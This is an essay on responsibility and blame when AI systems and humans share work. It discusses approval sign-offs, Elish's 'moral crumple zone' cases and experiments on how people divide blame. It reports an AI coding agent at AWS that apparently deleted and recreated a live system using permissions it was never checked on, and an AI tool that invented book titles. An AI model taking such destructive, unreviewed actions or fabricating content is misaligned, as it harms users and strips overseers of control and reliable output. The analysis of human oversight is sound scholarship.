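| Gap | What is missing | What a sign-off can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nothing by itself, because blame depends on what the approver knew and could do |
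| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | Identify someone to ask, who may or may not understand the decision |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to a public forum | Identify an official, though the explanation may lie with programmers or contractors |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Assign the duty in advance, but not supply the time or skill |

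The problem of many hands could produce a culpability gap before AI existed, but AI adds systems whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will have less reason to be careful.

A sign-off cannot close this gap, because signing does not make anyone culpable. Whether the engineer is to blame depends on whether she could have done a proper check. If she had seven minutes and no test data, she has a good excuse, and if nobody else is to blame, the gap remains even though she signed. If she had twenty minutes and the data but skipped the test, she is to blame, and there was no gap to fill.

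Moral accountability has better prospects, provided the approver understands what she approved. Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* (2026) counts a human as being in the loop only if she can understand the decisions the AI system proposes and knows enough about how that particular system works. The engineer can at least read the rule and explain what it does, whereas a doctor may be unable to explain why a diagnostic system flagged a scan as suspicious.

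Some workers have to explain AI decisions they don't understand. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Lee, Mutlu and Lee with 16 people who used AI systems at work. In some jobs, the AI system made decisions such as whether to grant a loan, and the worker had to explain them to the customer. One finance worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show how an organisation can have a named person for every decision and still have nobody who can explain it.

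Public accountability applies mainly to government. When a public agency automates its decisions, much of the discretion moves from the officials who deal with citizens to the programmers and data analysts who build the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A citizen can ask the official who signed such a decision to explain it, but that official may have no more access to the reasons than the citizen does.

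A sign-off may help most with active responsibility, because it can give someone a duty before anything goes wrong. But people can fail in that duty because they don't know they have it, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Telling the engineer that she must protect customers from bad fraud rules deals only with the first problem. It may also persuade the developer that protecting customers is now the engineer's job.

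### Tracing responsibility back to the manager

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a gap in blame. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies, so the technology itself does not create a gap. Johannes Himmelreich challenged the premise about control in the weapons case, arguing that a commander who decides whether to deploy an autonomous weapon can have control over whether it inflicts harm, even without choosing its targets.

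Tracing means looking for responsibility in an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci turn tracing into a requirement for designing systems. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use must know enough about its capabilities and limits. That person must also understand that they may have to answer for what the system does, and be able to do so. A car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road can be culpable for what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that the developers are culpable, since they have less say in such decisions.

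Khomkhunsorn's *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025) concludes that there is no culpability gap, but that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. If that is right, companies should worry less about finding someone to blame and more about whether people can explain the system and prevent harm.

Under tracing, the bank manager who set the review quota can be responsible even though she is not counterfactually responsible. This depends on whether she knew, or should have known, what kind of harm the quota risked. If the engineer had told her that a fraud rule takes twenty minutes to review, and she kept a quota that allowed seven, she clearly knew or should have known. If nobody told her, she should probably have asked, since anyone who sets a time limit for reviews ought to find out how long a review takes.

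Tracing is harder when different people hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. Suppose the manager knows how little time the engineer has but believes, on good evidence, that the AI reviewer catches nearly everything. The team that runs the AI reviewer knows it judges fraud rules poorly but assumes the engineer checks those carefully. Neither can see the danger. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's condition would fail here, so the bank should change the system until someone knows about both problems. That would help in future, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame for the accounts already frozen, unless someone more senior should have brought the two teams together.

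Investigators also need evidence from outside the approval record. *AI Workslop*, an ethical analysis of poor AI-assisted work, warns against inferring from a bad result that the worker made little effort, because the cause could also be poor guidance, pressure at work or the limits of the AI system. A bad approval can have the same causes, and investigators who look only at who clicked "approve" will miss pressures such as an approval quota.

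Even if the manager is at fault, we can still ask what she is responsible for. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what a lift then does. By the same reasoning, the manager would be responsible for a reckless quota but not for the frozen accounts. But frozen accounts are a predictable result of rushing the review of fraud rules, just as crashes are a predictable result of drunk driving, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for them. It would seem less fair if the rushed review had led to a bizarre harm unrelated to fraud checks.

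Tracing can also go back well beyond the system's operator. In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the human operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some blame also belongs to Uber, for testing features on public roads before they were safe, and to the state authorities, who allowed the tests to attract technology companies. People further back in the chain have more power over the conditions but know less about the particular danger.

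Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that some culpability gaps will occur but deny that they are a moral problem. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. AI failures could also be acceptable if the technology reduces total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. A customer whose account is frozen by the best possible fraud filter would then be unlucky, but nobody would have wronged them.

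Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it means for AI. If technical experts set the standard, they may also honestly conclude that they met it when the public would disagree. The bank has a similar conflict of interest, because it saves money on reviews while mistakes harm its customers, and this is a good reason not to let it set the standard alone. But Simpson and Müller seem right that some harms are nobody's fault, and that looking for a culprit in those cases is a mistake.

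### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. The frozen accounts make this plausible, because the customers could demand an explanation from the developer who instructed the agent, the engineer, the owner of the release gate and the manager, and each would owe them one.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this into an account of who must answer for an AI agent. They call the obligation "strict moral answerability" because a person can have it without being at fault. Someone whose role is to guard against a type of harm must explain themselves when that harm occurs. They are open to blame unless they can show that they did nothing wrong or that they had a good excuse for what they did wrong.

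One objection is that people should not have to answer for harms they could not have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. Kiener replies that people also have an earlier opportunity, when they can take precautions against that type of harm. Anyone who had this opportunity can be asked how they used it, even if the particular harm came as a complete surprise.

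This matters most if everyone at the bank took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the flaw. Strict answerability still gives the customers someone who has to explain how the bank tested the rule and why that seemed sufficient, but no one to blame. Whether this closes the gap depends on which kind of responsibility was missing. Matthias counts both explaining oneself and being a fair target of resentment or praise as forms of responsibility, and requires control for both. Kiener's argument suggests that this is too strict for explanations, since people can often explain decisions whose results they could not control, but Matthias may still be right that blame requires control.

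On this account, one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The person overseeing an AI agent and the company that supplied the agent can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues think the remaining problem, the order in which to demand answers, is manageable. That may be optimistic for an approval chain. Four people who each owe a full explanation can all truthfully say that the others contributed to the harm, and a customer outside the bank may not know that any of them exist.

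Poor records make it harder to assign responsibility. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that the combined behaviour of AI agents can cause harm that can't be traced to any single decision. Working out who is responsible then requires an explicit record of where each contribution came from. Without that record, many people could be responsible but impossible to identify, which is little better for a customer than if nobody were responsible.

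A recent paper in *Digital Society* seems to point the other way. According to SmarterArticles' summary, it describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an AI agent's workflow. The same chain could show both this pattern and abundance, because each extra step can add people who owe an explanation while leaving each of them with less knowledge of the whole and less control over it. The bank's customers might then receive four explanations without learning why their accounts were frozen.

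### Whether the real problem is a lack of control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that AI creates no responsibility gap. If nobody did anything wrong, nobody deserves blame for the harm, so no blame is missing. If somebody did, people such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They argue that the debate should be about control instead, because they think the problem that needs solving is the "control gap" that exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable.

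The bank had a control gap before it froze any accounts. It was sending the engineer more changes than she could review properly, and nothing in the chain tested new fraud rules on past payments. Whoever was to blame for the first failure, making that test automatic would reduce the risk of another, while only dismissing the engineer would leave her replacement facing the same risk.

Questions of responsibility remain even when the focus is on control. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and has a duty to keep the system within that limit. If nobody at the bank has accepted that duty, there is a gap in active responsibility, which may be why the control gap persists.

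Baum and colleagues also see closing the control gap as the main task, and propose a way to do it for AI agents. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She can't approve every action without losing the agent's benefit, and if she only looks at overall patterns afterwards, she may discover problems too late. They suggest that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, covering what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider and when it must refer a decision to a person. She would then review the agent's actions and revise the agenda.

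This can reveal failures that approving individual actions would miss. The secretary might decline each meeting for a good reason but still turn away mostly students over a week, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would probably have approved each refusal individually, even though she would not have approved of turning away mostly students.

An agenda for the bank's coding agent might require it to refer to the fraud staff any rule that would match more than a certain number of payments. Responsibility would then depend on what went wrong.

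| What happened | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Nobody included the requirement, although they should have | The person responsible for the agenda, who may also be to blame |
| The agenda included it, but the system failed to make the agent comply | The company that supplied the system |
| The agenda was reasonable and everyone followed it, but harm occurred anyway | The person responsible for the agenda, without blame |

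This makes the engineer's sign-off somewhat less important. The main question becomes who set the conditions under which the agent worked, and whether they kept checking that those conditions were adequate. Baum and colleagues say organisations must treat the time this work takes as non-negotiable, so a manager could not simply move it to someone with no time for it. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which people write agendas and hold inspections that change nothing, and say nobody should deploy a system that can't be overseen properly.

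Their account of responsibility covers only one person overseeing one or more AI agents. It leaves out oversight shared by several people, joint negotiation by several agents and oversight by an institution. The bank's chain has several people and several AI systems, all working for an institution. To use the framework, the bank would have to decide whose agenda the agent follows. The developer gave the agent its instructions, the engineer approves its work and the manager decides how much work there will be, so each could reasonably assume that writing the agenda was someone else's job.

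## The moral crumple zone: how blame falls on the nearest human

When several people and machines contribute to a failure and nobody has worked out their shares of responsibility, the blame often goes to whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that automated systems take over much of the control, while laws and habits leave the responsibility with the human operator. When the system fails, the operator becomes its moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the operator. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

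### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while clearing a blocked pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed how much water was left, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

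Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had built a control room that misled the people in it. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points out that "human error" in such accounts usually means the operator's error, even though designers and managers are also human.

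Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with fewer automatic protections. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The remedy was to push the nose down, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to do so. But the plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became plausible again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to trigger it.

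French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of the frozen sensors, the plane's feedback to the pilots, and the pilots' training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. She cites guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The certification does not cover whether a startled pilot who rarely flies by hand can use that time. If the pilot gets that time and the handover still fails, the autopilot has met its standard and the failure is treated as the pilot's.

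That description is too strong for Flight 447, because the sensors failed too. The guidance covers small aeroplanes, not airliners. But the same reasoning applies wherever a rule treats a machine as working correctly because a human had a chance to step in.

A separate US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. Elish notes that the regulation has stayed the same for decades, while computers have taken over much of the flying.

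These rules make a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat. Someone chooses a scapegoat and could have chosen somebody else, but in a moral crumple zone, the operator's role and the definition of a working machine largely determine who will take the blame before anything goes wrong.

### Why the technicians escaped blame for the Therac-25

Elish does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine could deliver radiation while its screen indicated that it had not, so technicians gave the patient more doses. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer.

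Elish suggests several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. At Three Mile Island, reporters needed an explanation within days, and early accounts came from the plant's management and the regulator. The Therac-25 technicians also had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. The nuclear operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and the pilots had the information but were badly placed to act on it. Finally, the Therac-25 plainly failed to work as designed, whereas the automation in the other two cases mostly worked as intended.

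One counterexample cannot show which of these differences mattered most. But the second makes it harder for approvers to escape blame. They had the work in front of them when they signed, so they cannot easily argue that they could not have seen the fault, especially once somebody has pointed to the faulty line.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

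| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
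| 0.02 | Disengages when she steers | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms and relied on the driver to act in a real emergency, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, so it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

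The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. Vasquez's lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

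Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop properly monitoring a system that seldom fails.

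The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" and "contributing factors" as a ranking of fault.

The public had suspected Vasquez much earlier. Elish notes that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so the case went to another county. In March 2019, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further explanation, according to Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019)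 reported.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticised the decision to charge only the driver. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

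Both were right. Vasquez knew her job, could have seen Herzberg and had time to stop, so she deserved some blame. But Uber knew that its drivers used their phones, and it had removed the second person and the second braking system that could have compensated for an inattentive driver. When Uber resumed testing, it restored both and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It could have taken those precautions before the crash, so it had more ways to prevent it than Vasquez, who could only have watched the road.

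### From operating a machine to approving its work

Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal for cars to change lanes by themselves once the driver "signed off" by using the turn signal. The driver would be approving the lane change but hardly operating the car. An engineer who approves an AI agent's code is in a similar position.

In some ways the engineer is better off than a driver or a pilot. She doesn't have to take over a failing machine within seconds, and she can refuse a change or ask questions about it. But her sign-off makes her easier to blame, because it records that she accepted the work. Investigators had to reconstruct what Vasquez was doing from video and phone records, while investigators at the bank only need to look up who approved the fraud rule.

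The reasoning behind autopilot certification also applies here. Suppose the bank describes its AI reviewer as advisory and tells engineers to check everything themselves. If the AI reviewer misses a fault, it has still worked as described, because nobody was supposed to rely on it. The bank therefore recognises only the engineer's failure. It may know that nobody could check every change properly in the time available, but its rules are written as if somebody did.

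Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* argues that an institution can blame the human reviewer or say that the system acted alone, whichever suits it. It describes hiring systems in which the reviewer can only approve the AI's recommendations. The reviewer's signature then gives the institution somebody to blame but does little to protect the rejected applicant.

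Some workers have to defend AI decisions they have no power to approve. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study by Lee, Mutlu and Lee, calls them "explainers-of-record". One worker said of customers: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

These workers wanted explanations they could use with customers, such as what an applicant could change to get a different result. They also wanted to be able to override the system when it had missed something about the customer's circumstances. An explanation would help the worker answer for the decision, while an override would give them some control over it. A worker who gets only the explanation may sound more responsible for the decision without having any more power to correct it.

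Workers may also unintentionally hide the AI system's part. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that found employees rarely passed on AI outputs unchanged. Rewriting an output can improve it, but customers and managers may then attribute all of it to the employee. Neither study shows that employers punished these workers for the AI systems' mistakes.

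### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, went down while engineers were using Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The report describes at least two AWS outages after engineers let AI tools make changes without oversight. The tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not yet require a second person to review what they did.

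Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The company also said the outage affected only one service, used for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and it denied the report of a second AWS outage. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepted that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that this time an AI agent had made it.

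The two explanations are compatible. If Kiro deleted something it should not have, both its action and the permissions that allowed it caused the outage. Amazon chose "user error" over "AI" as if one ruled out the other, and that choice left its product's reputation intact.

A similar argument followed outages at Amazon's online store in March 2026. More than 22,000 people reported problems during one of them, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. It also reported that a senior vice president had written to staff about new safeguards, including a requirement that senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

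Amazon denied that it had introduced any new approval requirement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

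It is hard to see how inaccurate advice from an AI tool could be unrelated to AI. "User error" covers only the last step, when the engineer followed advice that they should perhaps have checked. Before that, somebody had left the wiki out of date, and the tool had presented its contents as current guidance.

Even so, this is not a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Amazon admitted that its own systems had made the error worse, and it updated its internal guidance. It did not name the engineer, and neither its statements nor these news reports show that it punished anyone. But Amazon did protect the reputation of its AI tools by attributing failures to their users, which is part of what Elish describes.

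The reported sign-off rule would be a natural response to such outages, whether or not Amazon adopted it. A senior engineer might catch mistakes that a junior one would miss. But if senior engineers got no extra time, the rule would add to a review workload that many engineers already struggle with and mainly change who gets blamed for the next failure. Amazon does say that after the December outage it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. That review happens before a person or tool can do damage. The reviewer also doesn't have to read all the code an agent might write to judge whether it needs permission to delete things.

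### Invented books in the *Chicago Sun-Times*

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, most of which did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer for a company that sold the supplement to newspapers, had used AI to produce the list and had not checked it. The company ended its relationship with him, and he publicly accepted the blame. *The Moral Crumple Zone*, a commentary in the KenRadio newsletter, describes him as a moral crumple zone because he was the subcontractor left to bear the consequences after the publishing firm pointed to him.

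That description is only partly fair. Buscaglia chose to use the AI system, and he could have found the invented titles in minutes by looking them up. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, he had no misleading instruments. Courts have penalised lawyers who similarly cited cases that AI systems had invented.

But other people could also have looked up the titles. Any editor who checked the list, at the company that sold the supplement or at the newspaper that ran it, would have found the same errors. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. So the newsroom's journalists were not guilty of a careless check, but the newspaper had printed the supplement under its own name without an editorial check. Buscaglia deserved blame for the list, as did the companies that published it unchecked.

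### Telling misplaced blame from deserved blame

A careless operator can also claim to be in a moral crumple zone. *Bad, mad, and cooked* describes an operator in this position as potentially blameworthy, but unable to have caused the harm without the technology around them. Needing the technology to cause harm can't be enough to excuse anyone, since a drunk driver could not have caused a crash without a car.

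Drawing on research on industrial accidents, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unsafe at any AUC* that investigators should generally start by assuming that the people running a system were trying to avoid failure and making the best judgements they could with the information they had. The evidence can overturn that assumption, as it did for Vasquez, but it makes investigators examine what the person knew and could do before deciding that they were careless.

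The control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility then lead to three questions about the nearest human.

| Person | Could they have recognised the problem? | Did they have a realistic way to prevent the harm? | Who else had control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Only in part, because the instruments misled them | Yes, but they lacked the information to choose it | Managers and control-room designers |
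| Flight 447 pilots | Yes, though the warnings were confusing | Yes, for the first few minutes | Airbus, the airline and regulators |
| Therac-25 technicians | Hardly, apart from patients' reports of pain | Very little | The manufacturer |
| Uber's safety driver | Yes, by watching the road | Yes | Uber and the state of Arizona |
| The freelance writer | Yes, by looking up the books | Yes | The supplement's seller and the newspaper |
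| The bank's engineer, with seven minutes and no test data | Probably not | Only by refusing changes she could not test | The manager who set her workload |

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, blaming the person for the harm is probably a mistake. If both answers are yes, the person may deserve blame if they also failed to take reasonable care. The last question still matters in that case, because blaming one person, even deservedly, can be wrong if it replaces blaming others who share responsibility. For example, someone can accept Vasquez's conviction and still think Uber's managers got off too lightly.

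It also helps to ask whether another competent person would have done the same in that job. If many would have, something about the job is probably at fault. At Uber, the 18 drivers caught using phones were a sign of a wider problem at the company. But as Thompson argued about officials, people are still responsible for what they did even if others would have done the same.

Elish's evidence is limited to how the American press and public saw a few famous accidents. She did not set out to study legal liability or measure how often operators take undue blame, but she argues that public perceptions can influence accident reports and legal decisions. The Uber case is consistent with that, but prosecutors may have charged Vasquez simply because the evidence against her was strong.

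Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. Unfair blame for the remaining accidents is therefore not a reason to go back to flying by hand. Safer automation can make operators look worse. Suppose automation cuts the number of accidents from 100 to 20, and those involving pilot error from 60 to 16. Pilot error now causes far fewer accidents, but its share has risen from 60% to 80%, so a newspaper could truthfully report that pilots are to blame for most crashes.

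Misplaced blame also leaves the cause of the failure unfixed, as it would if the bank only replaced its engineer. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a human more responsible when that human works with AI, and warns that unfair blame can distort what an organisation learns from its failures.

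## Experiments on who feels responsible and who gets blamed

Experiments can change one factor at a time to test how responsible operators feel while they work, and whether people would divide the blame differently if a second person were in the machine's place. Elish's cases can't show either of these, but nearly all of the experiments use invented failures.

### Six options, or only one

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when an AI system narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone that flew itself until it got into trouble, for example in bad weather. The screen then listed six actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, participants could select all six actions, or a simulated AI system had greyed out two, four or five of them. In the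 last flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for it.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could choose from two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it happened. Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions, so a second option seems to have preserved most of the feeling of responsibility. Participants with one action did not compensate by holding the drone's developer more responsible.

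Nobody in any group could have prevented that last crash, so none of them was responsible for it under the formal definition of counterfactual responsibility. Yet those with at least two options felt more responsible than those with one. How responsible people felt seems to have depended on having what looked like a real choice, whether or not any of the options would have worked.

That matters because a company can easily add options that do nothing. Faas and colleagues call these "pseudo-choices" and argue that they make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible. The option to reject every action was probably one, because a drone in trouble needed intervention, and participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of their decisions. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But the options in the last flight were useless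 too, and participants who had several still felt responsible, presumably because they did not know the options were useless. Pseudo-choices might therefore keep approvers feeling responsible until they learn that their choices change nothing.

An approver whose screen offers only an "approve" button is in much the same position as the participants who had only one action. Adding a "reject" button gives her a real choice only if pressing it leads to something better. When the bank's engineer rejects a new fraud rule, the old rule stays in place, which is a real alternative. But if her manager sends every rejected change back unaltered the next morning, she has something close to a pseudo-choice.

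Participants with only one option made better decisions in the first nine flights, because the AI system always left the right action available. Greying out two or four of the wrong actions did not significantly improve decisions. The only restriction that clearly helped left the human nothing to decide, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. Their participants were not trained operators, however, and no real drone was at risk.

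### An AI system in place of a colleague

Every participant in the drone experiment worked with an AI system, so the experiment can't show whether people feel differently about sharing a task with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues made that comparison in the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. The 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, depending on the version. An audit had found the two-member team responsible for an error, but participants weren't told which member had made it.

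Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the person. In some studies they imagined being that person, and in others they judged another employee.

| Error | Person judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first study) | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified financial information | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
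| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Loans too large to repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Discrimination (fourth study) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Discrimination (fourth study) | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The person's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner. The paper's overview puts the largest difference at 14 points because it lists 65.6 instead of 64.6, but the regression results fit the lower figure. The severity of the error made no significant difference.

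Taking a higher share of responsibility with an AI partner did not always mean that people blamed themselves more than the AI system. In the first study, participants with an AI partner put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves. Those with a human partner put only 41% on themselves, so people were more willing to pass responsibility to a colleague than to a machine. Answers also varied much more when the partner was an AI system. Most people seem to have split responsibility fairly evenly between two humans but disagreed about how much an AI system could bear.

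Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to act independently. On this account, people see the AI system as bound by its role and the human as the one who could have questioned the result. Participants saw the person as more autonomous next to an AI system than next to a colleague, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point difference. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the answer they had just given. Participants' views of how much of a mind the AI system had did not explain the effect.

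All four studies used short written scenarios about lending. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, or publicly commit to their methods and analyses beforehand, so it is harder to rule out that they chose analyses that gave favourable results. The effect appeared in every study, which is reassuring, but participants only imagined working with the AI system, and nobody's job was at stake.

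### When the driver and the car both fail

The loan scenarios left open who had made the mistake, but in an approval chain, investigators often know that both the AI system and the person missed the fault. The closest experiments to that situation involve cars with two drivers, one who drives and one who watches and should step in when the first makes an error.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge crashes in which the first driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the second failed to swerve. An earlier version, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average ratings from a study of 786 people, on a 0 to 100 scale that combines blame with causal responsibility.

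| First driver | Second driver | Blame for the first | Blame for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Humans received between 73 and 78 points of blame, whether they shared the car with a human or a machine. Machines received less blame when the other driver was a human (53 or 57 points) than when it was another machine (68 or 69). The scores hardly depended on which of the two drove and which watched. If approval chains work the same way, the engineer would be blamed about as much for checking before the AI system as for checking after it.

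The machine's advantage appeared only when both drivers made a mistake. When the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, the second driver received between 81 and 87 points, with no reliable difference between humans and machines.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The gap between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies and 11 when participants read realistic newspaper articles. It was only 2.6 points in the last study, in which a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans also read such articles. Awad and colleagues stress that the human received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups. But a gap that small would probably matter less to the engineer than what the incident report said about her.

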